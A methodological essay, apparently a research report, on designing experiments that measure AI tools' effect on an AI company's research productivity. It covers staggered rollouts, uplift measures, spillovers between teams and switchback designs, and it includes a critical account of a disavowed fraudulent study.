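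"Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs" tests its estimator on a training programme for Chicago police officers, which had randomised start dates. The original study of the programme reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but a statistical error had inflated its results. A corrected analysis, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, found no significant effect on complaints but could not rule out a reduction of up to 33%. The more efficient estimator could rule out reductions larger than 13%, and its standard errors were between 1.4 and 8.4 times smaller across the outcomes. An AI company should not expect such a large gain in precision, because the theory behind the estimator's weights assumes a large number of units, and Chicago has many more police officers than any AI company has research teams.

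With random start dates, the company can also use a permutation test. An analyst shuffles the dates among the teams many times in the data, recalculates the effect each time, and counts how often the shuffled dates produce an effect as large as the real dates did. If the tool had no effect on any team, the real result should usually resemble the shuffled ones. The test is valid even with few teams, though it then has little power to detect a real effect.

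### What a rollout can no longer measure

Once the last team has the tool, no team without it is left for comparison. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) explains that the newer methods estimate the period constants λₜ from untreated units, and there are none after the last start date. If research output then doubles, the company can't use the rollout to tell how much of the increase came from the tool and how much came from a new shipment of chips.

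The longest wait therefore limits how long the company can follow the tool's effect. If the first team starts in January and the last in July, the company can measure the first team's gain over six months, but it can follow a team that starts in June for only one. Some effects may take longer than six months to appear. If a team uses AI to choose better projects, for example, the benefit might not be visible until the projects finish. The company could measure such effects by making some teams wait for a year, but those teams would lose more as the tool improved.

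A model update in the middle of the rollout causes a different problem. The comparison with waiting teams is still valid, but it measures the effect of whatever model the company offered at the time. Suppose that in the three-team example a new model replaces the old one at the start of period 3. The early team's gain rises from 2 to 6, which could be due to either practice or the new model. The late team starts on the new model and gains 2 in its first period, just as the early team did on the old one, which suggests that practice caused the rise. That inference assumes that the two teams respond alike, which becomes reasonable with many teams and random dates. It also assumes that the new model does not help experienced users more than beginners, which random dates do not ensure.

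If the company wants to measure the effect of the update itself, it can also randomise which teams get the new model first. The teams still using the old model are then an active comparator, as in METR's pilot. Such a trial would have to be quick because AI companies release new models so often.

### A rollout in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a Fortune 500 software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI tool in stages, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 appear in the data after getting access.

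Local managers chose when each worker started, so the start dates were not random. Workers first had to attend a three-hour online training session, only two people ran these sessions, and the company had a limited budget for the tool. Managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would still get answers, which meant the rollout went person by person. The average share of a team's active workers with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Dividing teams this way did less harm than it would in research, because support staff work alone and the quality of one person's work does not directly affect another's.

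Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never got it. But the workers whom managers chose to receive the tool had already been resolving 2.0 an hour before they got it. Adjusting only for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.47 chats an hour, or 23.9%. The estimate fell to 0.30, or 15.2%, when they also adjusted for lasting differences between workers and for length of service. Less skilled and less experienced workers sped up by 30%, while the most skilled and experienced sped up only a little and their quality fell slightly.

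The standard regression and several of the newer estimators gave similar results, probably because the effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then levelled off, so comparisons with already treated workers introduced little bias. Early and late starters also showed similar effects, even though they may have used different versions of the model.

A more serious worry is that managers may have given stronger workers access first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by replacing each worker's own start date with the date on which anyone in the same team first got access. The estimated effects on chat length and chats handled per hour barely changed, but the estimated gain in resolved chats rose from 0.30 to 0.55 an hour. Favouritism towards strong workers would have inflated the original estimate, so the check shows no sign of it, but the gap between the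 two estimates leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain. The company also ran a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020. The researchers could not find out who was in the control group, so they had to compare the treated workers with everyone else who lacked access. A company that plans to learn from a rollout should at least keep a list of the workers in its control group.

### More code, but little more finished software

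A study that compares whole companies can follow the extra code further. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, between January 2021 and March 2026. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. It examines coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, separately from coding agents.

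| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (larger pieces of code sent for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but the only significant effect of assistants is on commits. The figures average over everyone in a firm, including programmers who rarely use the tool, so they may be lower than the effect on regular users.

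Finished work increased much less. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that programmers marked as complete in Jira, a project-management program. Both kinds of tool had small, positive effects that were not statistically significant, and for agents the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. A real gain could have been hidden if tasks had become bigger, but a machine-learning estimate of how long each task should take showed no such change.

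Code review seems to account for much of the gap. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code for revision. Trials that time only the programmer, as METR's and Google's did, capture any time saved in writing code but miss the resulting delay in review. A trial that assigns whole teams would capture that delay if the reviewers belong to the same team as the programmers. Otherwise, the delay spills over onto other teams.

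The study's weak point is that nobody randomised the adoption dates. Chen and Stratton argue that firms take different lengths of time over security checks, legal approval and pilots for reasons that have little to do with their growth. That is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year may also rush legal approval. The firms also weren't AI companies, which may have found ways to speed up review as well. The results are still a good reason not to assume that 30% more code means 30% more research.

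### The disavowed study of a materials laboratory

Neither of these studies randomised start dates or measured research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a preprint released in November 2024, appeared to do both. It described a randomised rollout of an AI tool in the laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. MIT, where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, disavowed the paper six months later, and its numbers are not evidence of any effect of AI.

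According to the paper, the tool proposed recipes for new materials with properties that scientists specified. The company supposedly gave it to 1,018 scientists in 221 teams, in three randomly assigned waves of 404, 419 and 195 people about six months apart, starting in May 2022. Using a two-way fixed-effects regression on team output, Toner-Rodgers claimed that AI led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. He also claimed that the output of the top tenth of scientists rose by 81% while the bottom third hardly benefited, and that 82% of scientists surveyed reported being less satisfied with their work.

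The paper soon drew praise in the press from two of MIT's leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service referred to it. In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to the two economists with doubts. According to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart's investigation for The Wall Street Journal, Elkan thought the technology was too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company would keep such a success secret. Acemoglu and Autor took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

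MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 16, 2025) said that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that people should not rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT cited student privacy in withholding the details of its review, but said that the study's author was no longer at the university. According to an editor's note by The Atlantic, which had featured the study in a podcast, the preprint server arXiv has since removed the paper.

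Journal reporters Dugan and Lahart concluded that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study. Corning and 3M, two of the few US companies that might fit the description, told the reporters they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Corning had also won control of the web address corningresearch.com after a complaint to a United Nations agency, which found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He told other students, however, that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to withdraw. The reporters also found that an April 2024 draft had 421 teams, while later versions had 221.

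*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post by a materials scientist on the blog The BS Detector, described other warning signs. It pointed out that hardly any company has a thousand people discovering materials in fields as far apart as metal alloys and biomaterials. It also objected that nearly every analysis in the paper gave a clean, significant result, which is rare in a trial of something so complicated.

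The design also seems to lack controls for the headline effects, which are for the last five months of a sample that ended in June 2024. With three waves about six months apart, every team would have had the tool since about May 2023, so none would still have been waiting for it in those months.

The table meant to show that the three waves were alike is also inconsistent. It lists the share of scientists working on metals as 34% in the first two waves and 20% in the third, with a normalised difference (the gap divided by a typical standard deviation) of 0.04. The standard formula gives about 0.32 for those shares. Mistakes like these do not prove that the data were invented, since a genuine study can contain them, but any reader could have found them in the paper itself.

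## Choosing a measure of research output

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied produced 30% more code with coding agents but hardly any more finished work. A company that randomly gave agents to some of its teams could therefore report a large effect or almost none, depending on whether it counted code or finished work.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) gives an example with two kinds of task. An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but does not help with documents.

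| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per day without AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

Suppose a researcher working without AI finishes equal numbers of pull requests and documents in a day, and AI doubles the pull requests but leaves the number of documents unchanged. A trial would show that AI doubles output if it counted pull requests, has no effect if it counted documents, and raises output by 50% if it counted both. All three counts are accurate, but none measures how much more the day's work is worth, which is what the company wants to know.

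### Old tasks, new tasks and value

METR distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work that people did before they had it. If an engineer used to produce four documents and four pull requests in an 8-hour day, and the same work takes 6 hours with AI, this uplift is 8 / 6 = 1.33. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work people do now would take without AI. If the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests in 8 hours, and this would take 12 hours without AI, the uplift is 12 / 8 = 1.5. Uplift in value is the factor by which the work becomes more valuable. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the value of the engineer's day rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

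Value uplift is the closest of these measures to researcher uplift, and it lies between the other two. With AI, the engineer could finish the old day's work in 6 hours and use the other 2 to do a third more of everything, which would raise value by a third. The engineer will only choose a different mix if it is at least as good, so the new day is worth at least 4/3 times as much as the old one. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in 8 hours, for two-thirds of its value. The engineer chose the old mix instead, so the old day must have been worth at least that much, and the new day is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one.

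The limits are far apart when AI changes some tasks much more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three uplifts are 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If the hours a task takes are treated as its price, AI makes pull requests cheaper and the engineer buys more of them. A Laspeyres price index tracks the cost of the old basket of purchases, which here falls to 6/8 of its former level, and a Paasche index tracks the cost of the new basket, which falls to 8/12. The two uplifts are the inverses of these indices. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive the ordering from a theorem by the economist A. A. Konüs, which places the true cost of living between the two indices.

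Their proof assumes that doing twice as much of every task doubles the value, and that people divide their time as well as possible. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about value, and METR's economists replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones. The assumption about time looks more fragile. METR accepts that the order can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps, as the programmers in its early-2025 trial did.

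Many of the large figures for AI's effect are closer to uplift on new tasks. METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of coding-agent sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but the transcripts covered only tasks on which people had chosen to use the agent. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain was 3x in speed but between 1.4x and 2x in value, depending on the wording of the question.

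The kind of uplift a trial measures depends on who drew up the list of tasks and when, even if the tasks are randomised. METR thinks its trials probably used a mixture of old and new tasks, since the programmers chose them knowing they might be allowed to use AI. A trial that assigns whole teams lets each group choose its own work, so it can measure uplift in value, but only if the company can put a value on two different sets of work.

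### What eight times as much code implies

Merged code is the easiest output to count, but it leaves out many of the short scripts that researchers run once and throw away. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code at the time, but closer to 90% of all code that was of any use.

In July 2026, Kwa inferred the researcher uplift of 2.83 from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code by using a Cobb-Douglas function of code and all other work. If M is the factor by which code rises and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, the uplift is

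U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

This assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. Kwa also tried other values, and the answer barely changed.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers who can code faster move their time elsewhere. They would merge eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, and most of their gain would come from the hours this frees. When σ is high, they move their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same increase in code. Knowing the amount of code therefore rules out extreme cases that would remain possible if we knew only the speed of coding.

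The match is this close partly by luck, because the effects of changing σ cancel almost exactly when M is near e², or about 7.4. If code had risen by a factor of 20, the same three elasticities would give uplifts of 3.4, 4.5 and 6.0.

The result is also much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. A β of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.87, and 0.7 would give 4.29. Anthropic could narrow the range for β by recording how its researchers spend their time.

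For uplift to fall below 2 with β at 0.5, eight lines of new code would have to be worth less than four lines of old code. Kwa considers three ways in which this could happen:

- **Verbosity.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. Among ten programmers in METR's early-2025 trial, completed tasks added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed (a 95% interval). Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, uplift would then be between 1.84 and 2.08.
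- **Barely useful code.** Researchers may use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.
- **Misallocated time.** The model assumes that researchers divide their time so as to make the most progress, but some may write more code because AI has made it fun. Suppose σ is really 1 and AI makes coding 4.8 times as fast, but researchers enjoy it so much that they spend 83% of their time on it. They would still merge eight times as much code, but the neglect of their other work would reduce uplift to about 1.7.

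Kwa still thinks that uplift is probably above 2. Merged code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and the models behind the later rise to eight times did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of what is left after adjusting for this might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code, which is an uplift of about 1.6 by Kwa's formula. Anthropic could partly settle the dispute by checking samples of its code, which outsiders can't do.

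A randomised trial would not remove these doubts, because the AI tool itself causes the wordiness and the barely useful code. Both would be part of the measured effect.

### Finished projects and efficiency gains

Counting finished projects avoids the problem of wordy code, but AI can change what a team calls a project. The company could ask people outside the trial to record the size and expected value of every planned project before it assigns the tool. If it then followed only those projects, it would measure something close to uplift on old tasks, because a team would get no credit for replacing a planned project with a better one that AI had made possible. If it also counted new projects, someone would have to judge their value afterwards.

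Much of AI research aims to train a model to the same level of performance with less compute. These efficiency gains look more objective because a company can measure them and credit each one to the team that found it, but their size depends on how much waste there was to begin with. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on the starting code and is not a real-world training speedup. It is still fair to compare two models on the same code, but two research teams seldom start from the same code.

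Savings also overlap. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, and two teams each find a change that alone would reduce this to 80. Both changes remove some of the same waste, so together they only reduce it to 75. If the company credits each change as it arrives, the first team gets 20 units and the second gets 5, merely because it finished later. If AI helps a team finish first, this rule will exaggerate how much the tool adds. The company could test the changes in both orders and credit each team with the average, 12.5, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more changes, and each test uses compute.

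A saving found on a small model may also shrink or disappear on a large one. Testing every gain at full size would be very expensive, and it may be unnecessary, since a few large gains could account for most of the total.

### Grading write-ups without knowing who had AI

Expert grading can cover work that produces no code or measurable saving, such as showing that an idea does not work. Each team writes up its results, and someone removes the names and any mention of AI tools so that experienced researchers can grade the write-ups without knowing which group they came from. Graders who knew the group might give higher marks to the teams that had AI tools because they expected the tools to help.

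But researchers often disagree about research quality. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. When two researchers independently compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about afterwards.

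For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. A company running a trial can't count on that much agreement, because it has to grade all the work, not just the pairs with a clear winner.

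The effect of this noise is easy to estimate if graders are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each grader picks the better of two pieces of work with probability a, two graders agree with probability a² + (1−a)². Agreement of 77% then means a is about 0.87, and agreement of 53% means a is about 0.62. Suppose each pair contains one write-up from a team with AI and one from a team without it, and the AI team's work is truly better in 70% of pairs. Graders who agree 77% of the time would prefer the AI team's work in 65% of pairs, and graders who agree 53% of the time would prefer it in only 55%. To detect the effect, the company would need about twice as many pairs with the more reliable graders as with perfect ones, and about 17 times as many with the less reliable graders.

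Finished research may be easier to judge than proposals. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and results would settle some of those. Another 17% came from misreading the proposal, which a second reading might fix. But 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility, and results may not settle these. The company could reduce the noise by having several researchers grade each write-up, but this would take more of their time. AI graders would take less, but the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels only 60% of the time.

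More graders would not help if AI makes research look better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by AI models with papers people published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Graders swayed by good presentation could therefore favour the teams with AI. They might also recognise AI-written text, which would break the blinding. The company could have one editor rewrite all the results in the same format, then test the blinding by asking graders to guess which teams had AI.

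### Early measures and later progress

The company ultimately wants better models, but a trial that lasts a few months usually ends before anyone has trained a new model using its results. The company must therefore use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. Medical researchers do the same when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes.

A surrogate is reliable if the treatment affects the later outcome only through it. If S is the early measure, Y is later progress and A is 1 for teams with AI and 0 for the others, the requirement is roughly that

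E[Y | S, A = 1] = E[Y | S, A = 0]

Teams with the same early result (S) should later make the same progress (Y) on average, whether or not they had AI. If the company uses past records to predict Y from S, the relationship in those records must also still hold.

Suppose that in the past, one in ten experiments led to an improvement in the next model. During the trial, a team without AI runs 10 experiments and a team with AI runs 16, so the company predicts 60% more improvements. But the six extra experiments may be ones the team would once have rejected as unpromising. If only one in twenty of those succeeds, the true gain is 30%. If AI instead helps the team choose better experiments and 15% of all 16 succeed, the gain is 140% from the same number of experiments.

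AI may further weaken the link between code output and research progress as it improves. When writing code takes up much of researchers' time, a team that writes more code probably makes more progress. Once AI writes the code quickly, something else limits the team's progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and describes code output as easy to measure but hard to relate to research progress. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Records from before AI would therefore be least reliable for the work that the tools have changed most.

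The company could test its surrogate by following both groups' results until it trains the next model, then checking whether experiments from teams with AI were as likely to contribute to that model as experiments from teams without AI. It would still have to decide how to measure the new model's improvement. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

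## Spillovers between teams with and without AI tools

Comparing teams with and without an AI tool works only if a team's output does not depend on which other teams have the tool, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. Let dⱼ be 1 if team j has the tool and 0 if it does not. In a company with 20 teams, the output of team i could depend on the whole list of assignments, which gives it 2²⁰, or about a million, potential outcomes. Without interference there are only two:

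Yᵢ(d₁, d₂, …, d₂₀) = Yᵢ(dᵢ)

Most drug trials satisfy this assumption, since one patient's pills don't change another patient's blood pressure. An AI company almost certainly violates it, because its teams build on each other's work every day. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought spillovers were especially likely in workplaces, laboratories and classrooms, where people naturally exchange information. A company can forbid the control group from using the tool, which would be contamination, but it can't prevent spillovers without stopping colleagues from working together.

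The company usually wants to know the full effect, meaning average output if every team had the tool minus average output if none did. Spillovers can make a trial's result smaller or larger than that.

### How one team's AI tools affect another team

Shared code is probably the most common channel for spillovers. A team with a coding agent may write a faster data loader, and every other team can use it the next day. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents and quotes one surveyed engineer who described "creating tools for our team and others to use". Such tools raise the control teams' output, which makes the measured effect too small. If the shared code is full of bugs, the control teams lose time instead and the measured effect is too large.

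Internal results also spread between teams. When a team with AI tools finds a better way to train a model and posts it, the control teams adopt it too. Both groups then benefit from a gain that AI made possible, so the measured effect is too small. But if a control team had nearly finished a project on the same idea, that project loses most of its value, which widens the gap between the groups.

Help between colleagues usually makes AI's effect look too small as well. When someone with AI solves a problem for a colleague in the control group, the control group's output rises and the helper has less time for their own work. Interest in the tools also spreads between colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers had about three times the odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, one of the two agents, when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager already used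 it. Some of this may only reflect colleagues doing similar work, since nobody randomised who worked with whom.

AI can also reduce how much people help each other. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 62% of the programmers surveyed agreed that code review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. If junior researchers in the control group learn less because their usual reviewers now work with AI, the measured effect of the AI tools will be too large.

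Review queues have the same effect on the result. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a software company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The company nearly reached that goal after ten months, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Review also slowed in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. If control teams have to review the treated teams' extra code, they have less time for their own work. If the reviewing slows both groups equally, the comparison doesn't capture the loss. He, Agarwal and colleagues compared AI users with colleagues at the same company whose use had not changed, so their estimate may be too high for this reason.

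The loss to reviewers may be substantial. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after GitHub Copilot was introduced, the core programmers of software projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. The increase in reviewing can hardly explain the whole fall unless each review also became harder, which is possible because code written after Copilot's introduction needed more rework.

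People who change teams can also bias the comparison. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that firms benefit from other firms' AI investments when they hire people who learned to work with AI there. Moving between teams is easier than changing employers, and a researcher who leaves a treated team can take scripts and working methods to an untreated one, which makes the measured effect too small. If strong researchers transfer to treated teams to get the tool, the effect will look too large. The company can avoid this second error by counting everyone's output in the group where they started, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

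### Giving departments different shares of access

The difference between treated and control teams does not show how large these spillovers are, or whether they help or harm the control teams on balance. A company can find out by varying how many teams have the tool. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) analyses this approach under partial interference, where people affect others in their own group but not in other groups. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) showed that under this assumption, randomising in two stages can measure both a treatment's effect and its spillovers.

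In such a randomised-saturation design, an AI company would first randomly choose the share of teams in each department that get the tool, for example 0%, 50% or 100%. It would then randomly choose which teams get it in the 50% departments. Y(t, p) is the average output of teams with status t (1 with the tool, 0 without) in departments where a share p of teams has it. The full effect of the tool is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

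The table shows two invented cases, with output in experiments per team per month.

| Spillovers | 0% department | 50% department, without AI | 50% department, with AI | 100% department | Contrast within 50% departments | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 3 | 7 |
| Harmful | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

With helpful spillovers, a trial confined to the 50% departments would find a gain of 3, when the full effect is 7. The control teams already produce 2 more than they would if nobody had AI, and the treated teams would gain another 2 if the rest of their department had it. With harmful spillovers, the control teams lose 2, perhaps because they have to review the treated teams' code, and the treated teams would lose 1 if everyone else sent out code as fast as they do. The trial would find a gain of 5, when the full effect is 2.

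Comparing treated teams in the 50% departments with teams in the 0% departments gives 5 in the helpful case and 3 in the harmful one. This removes the distortion in the control group but doesn't measure what happens when everyone has the tool, so the company also needs the 100% departments.

If the company plans to leave half its teams without the tool, it should look at the average over all teams in the 50% departments. That average is 3.5 higher than in the 0% departments in the helpful case and 0.5 higher in the harmful case. Baird and colleagues call the harmful kind of spillover diversionary, because the treated teams gain partly at the expense of the others.

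The randomised-saturation design reduces precision. Teams in one department share managers and deadlines, so their outputs tend to rise and fall together, and ten teams in one department provide less information than ten teams in ten departments. Suppose a company has 12 departments of ten teams each, team output has a standard deviation of 4 experiments, and differences between departments account for 20% of the variance. With four departments at each level of access, Baird and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 1.5 for the full effect. Giving the tool to half the teams in every department would lower the standard error to about 0.65, but the measured difference between teams with and without the tool may be far from the full effect. The randomised-saturation trial would usually detect a full effect of 7 experiments and often miss one of 2.

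Partial interference is also hard to believe in a company where all departments share one codebase. If AI-built tools reach the 0% departments and raise their output from 10 to 11, the estimated full effect in the helpful case falls from 7 to 6.

### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) is the classic demonstration that some people's gains can be other people's losses. It reports a trial of intensive job counselling for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly chose what share of eligible people in each market to offer counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which people received the offer.

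According to a 2013 policy brief by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than people in the same area who were not offered it. But the people who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than job seekers in areas with no programme, so the net gain from an offer was about 0.4 points. In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer did 7.7 points worse than those in areas with no programme. Comparing people only within areas would have made the programme look like a success, with a gain of 2.5 points.

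Only 35% of the people offered counselling enrolled. The rest got no counselling but competed for the same jobs as those who enrolled, which helps explain why the average benefit of an offer was so small. The same could happen to researchers who have access to an AI tool but rarely use it.

How much displacement occurred is uncertain. Preliminary results in slides that Crépon, Duflo and colleagues presented in 2012 showed displacement among men but not women, and suggested that participants gained about twice as many jobs through the programme as others lost. The published paper, however, found very little net benefit. The treated group's advantage had disappeared after twelve months.

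Research teams compete less than job seekers do, because there is no fixed supply of discoveries. At an AI company, the gains of teams with AI tools are therefore unlikely to come entirely at the expense of teams without them. But teams do compete for compute and senior reviewers' time, and when a team with AI tools takes more of either, less is left for the teams without them.

### What people change when few colleagues have the tool

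Some benefits of a tool may appear only once colleagues have it too, like the rise from 15 to 17 in the helpful case. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues looked for such effects in a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024 (*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, 2025). Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into their software for email, documents and video meetings. The firms agreed to keep to the random assignment for six months.

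Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email (the intention-to-treat effect), from an average of 11.7 before the trial. Among people whom the assignment led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31% (the complier effect). Time in meetings did not change significantly, although people used Copilot more for meetings than for anything else. Dillon and colleagues attribute this difference to workers being able to reorganise their inbox alone but needing their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The results for documents fit this explanation less well. Copilot had its clearest effect on documents that several people edited, which were finished about 14% sooner, though each person can still write their own part faster without changing how the group works.

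For the median worker, only 11.9% of close coworkers had Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between workers above and below that median, but even in the group above it, only 37% of coworkers had access on average. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole team gets the tool, and the tool it tested was far less capable than those of 2026. The trial suggests that an AI company that gives a tool to a few people in each team will see changes in solitary work first, and may miss gains that require the team to reorganise.

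### Keeping the groups apart

The simplest remedy is to assign larger groups. If two teams share code and reviewers, the company can give the tool to both or neither, so that the result includes their effects on each other. Each merger makes the estimate less precise because it leaves fewer groups to compare.

The company could instead choose groups that have little to do with each other. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested physical separation and staggered schedules, but they also described a conflict between tight control and realism. The most isolated teams at an AI company may be working on secret projects that don't resemble the rest of its research. Forcing teams apart can also make the measured effect too large. If the company bars control teams from all code written with AI, they have to do without tools that someone would have written by hand in a company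 without AI, so their output falls below the true Y(0, 0).

The company can also use teams that work closely with both groups, such as those that maintain shared infrastructure, as buffers. It keeps them on their old tools during the trial and excludes their output from the comparison. If 10 of 30 equally informative teams serve as buffers, the standard error rises by about 22%. The result also no longer applies to infrastructure teams, which may have the most to gain from coding agents.

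Measuring exposure takes much less effort. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), which compares researchers who write with AI to those who do not, counts how many of each author's coauthors use AI. As a check, it repeats the analysis without comparison authors who already had a coauthor who used AI. An AI company could similarly record how often each control team runs AI-built tools and how much of the treated teams' code it reviews. Dropping the most exposed teams would remove the best-connected ones, which are probably not typical. Even if the company kept every team, the records would help it judge whether its result is more likely to be too small or too large.

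### Switching the whole company on and off

A switchback experiment gives all teams the tool in some periods and none of them the tool in others, instead of dividing them into two groups. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform with a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour affects the other drivers. The platform can instead treat the whole city as one unit and toss a coin every hour or two to choose the algorithm. At an AI company, a switchback comparison would include all the effects that teams have on each other within a period.

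The remaining problem is carryover, where the tool's effects last into later periods. The effect of higher prices on a ride-hailing platform typically fades within an hour or two, but a script that AI wrote in March still works in April. Suppose the company tosses a coin each month, and output depends on both the current month and the one before:

| | No AI last month | AI last month |
|---|---|---|
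| No AI this month | 10 | 12 |
| AI this month | 15 | 17 |

Months with AI average 16 and months without it average 11, so the company finds an effect of 5 when the full effect is 7. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that ignoring carryover can cause severe underestimates, and that discarding the data just after each switch helps. Here the company would keep only the months with the same assignment as the month before. It would then find the full effect of 7, but if it assigned each month by coin toss, a year would give it only five or six usable months.

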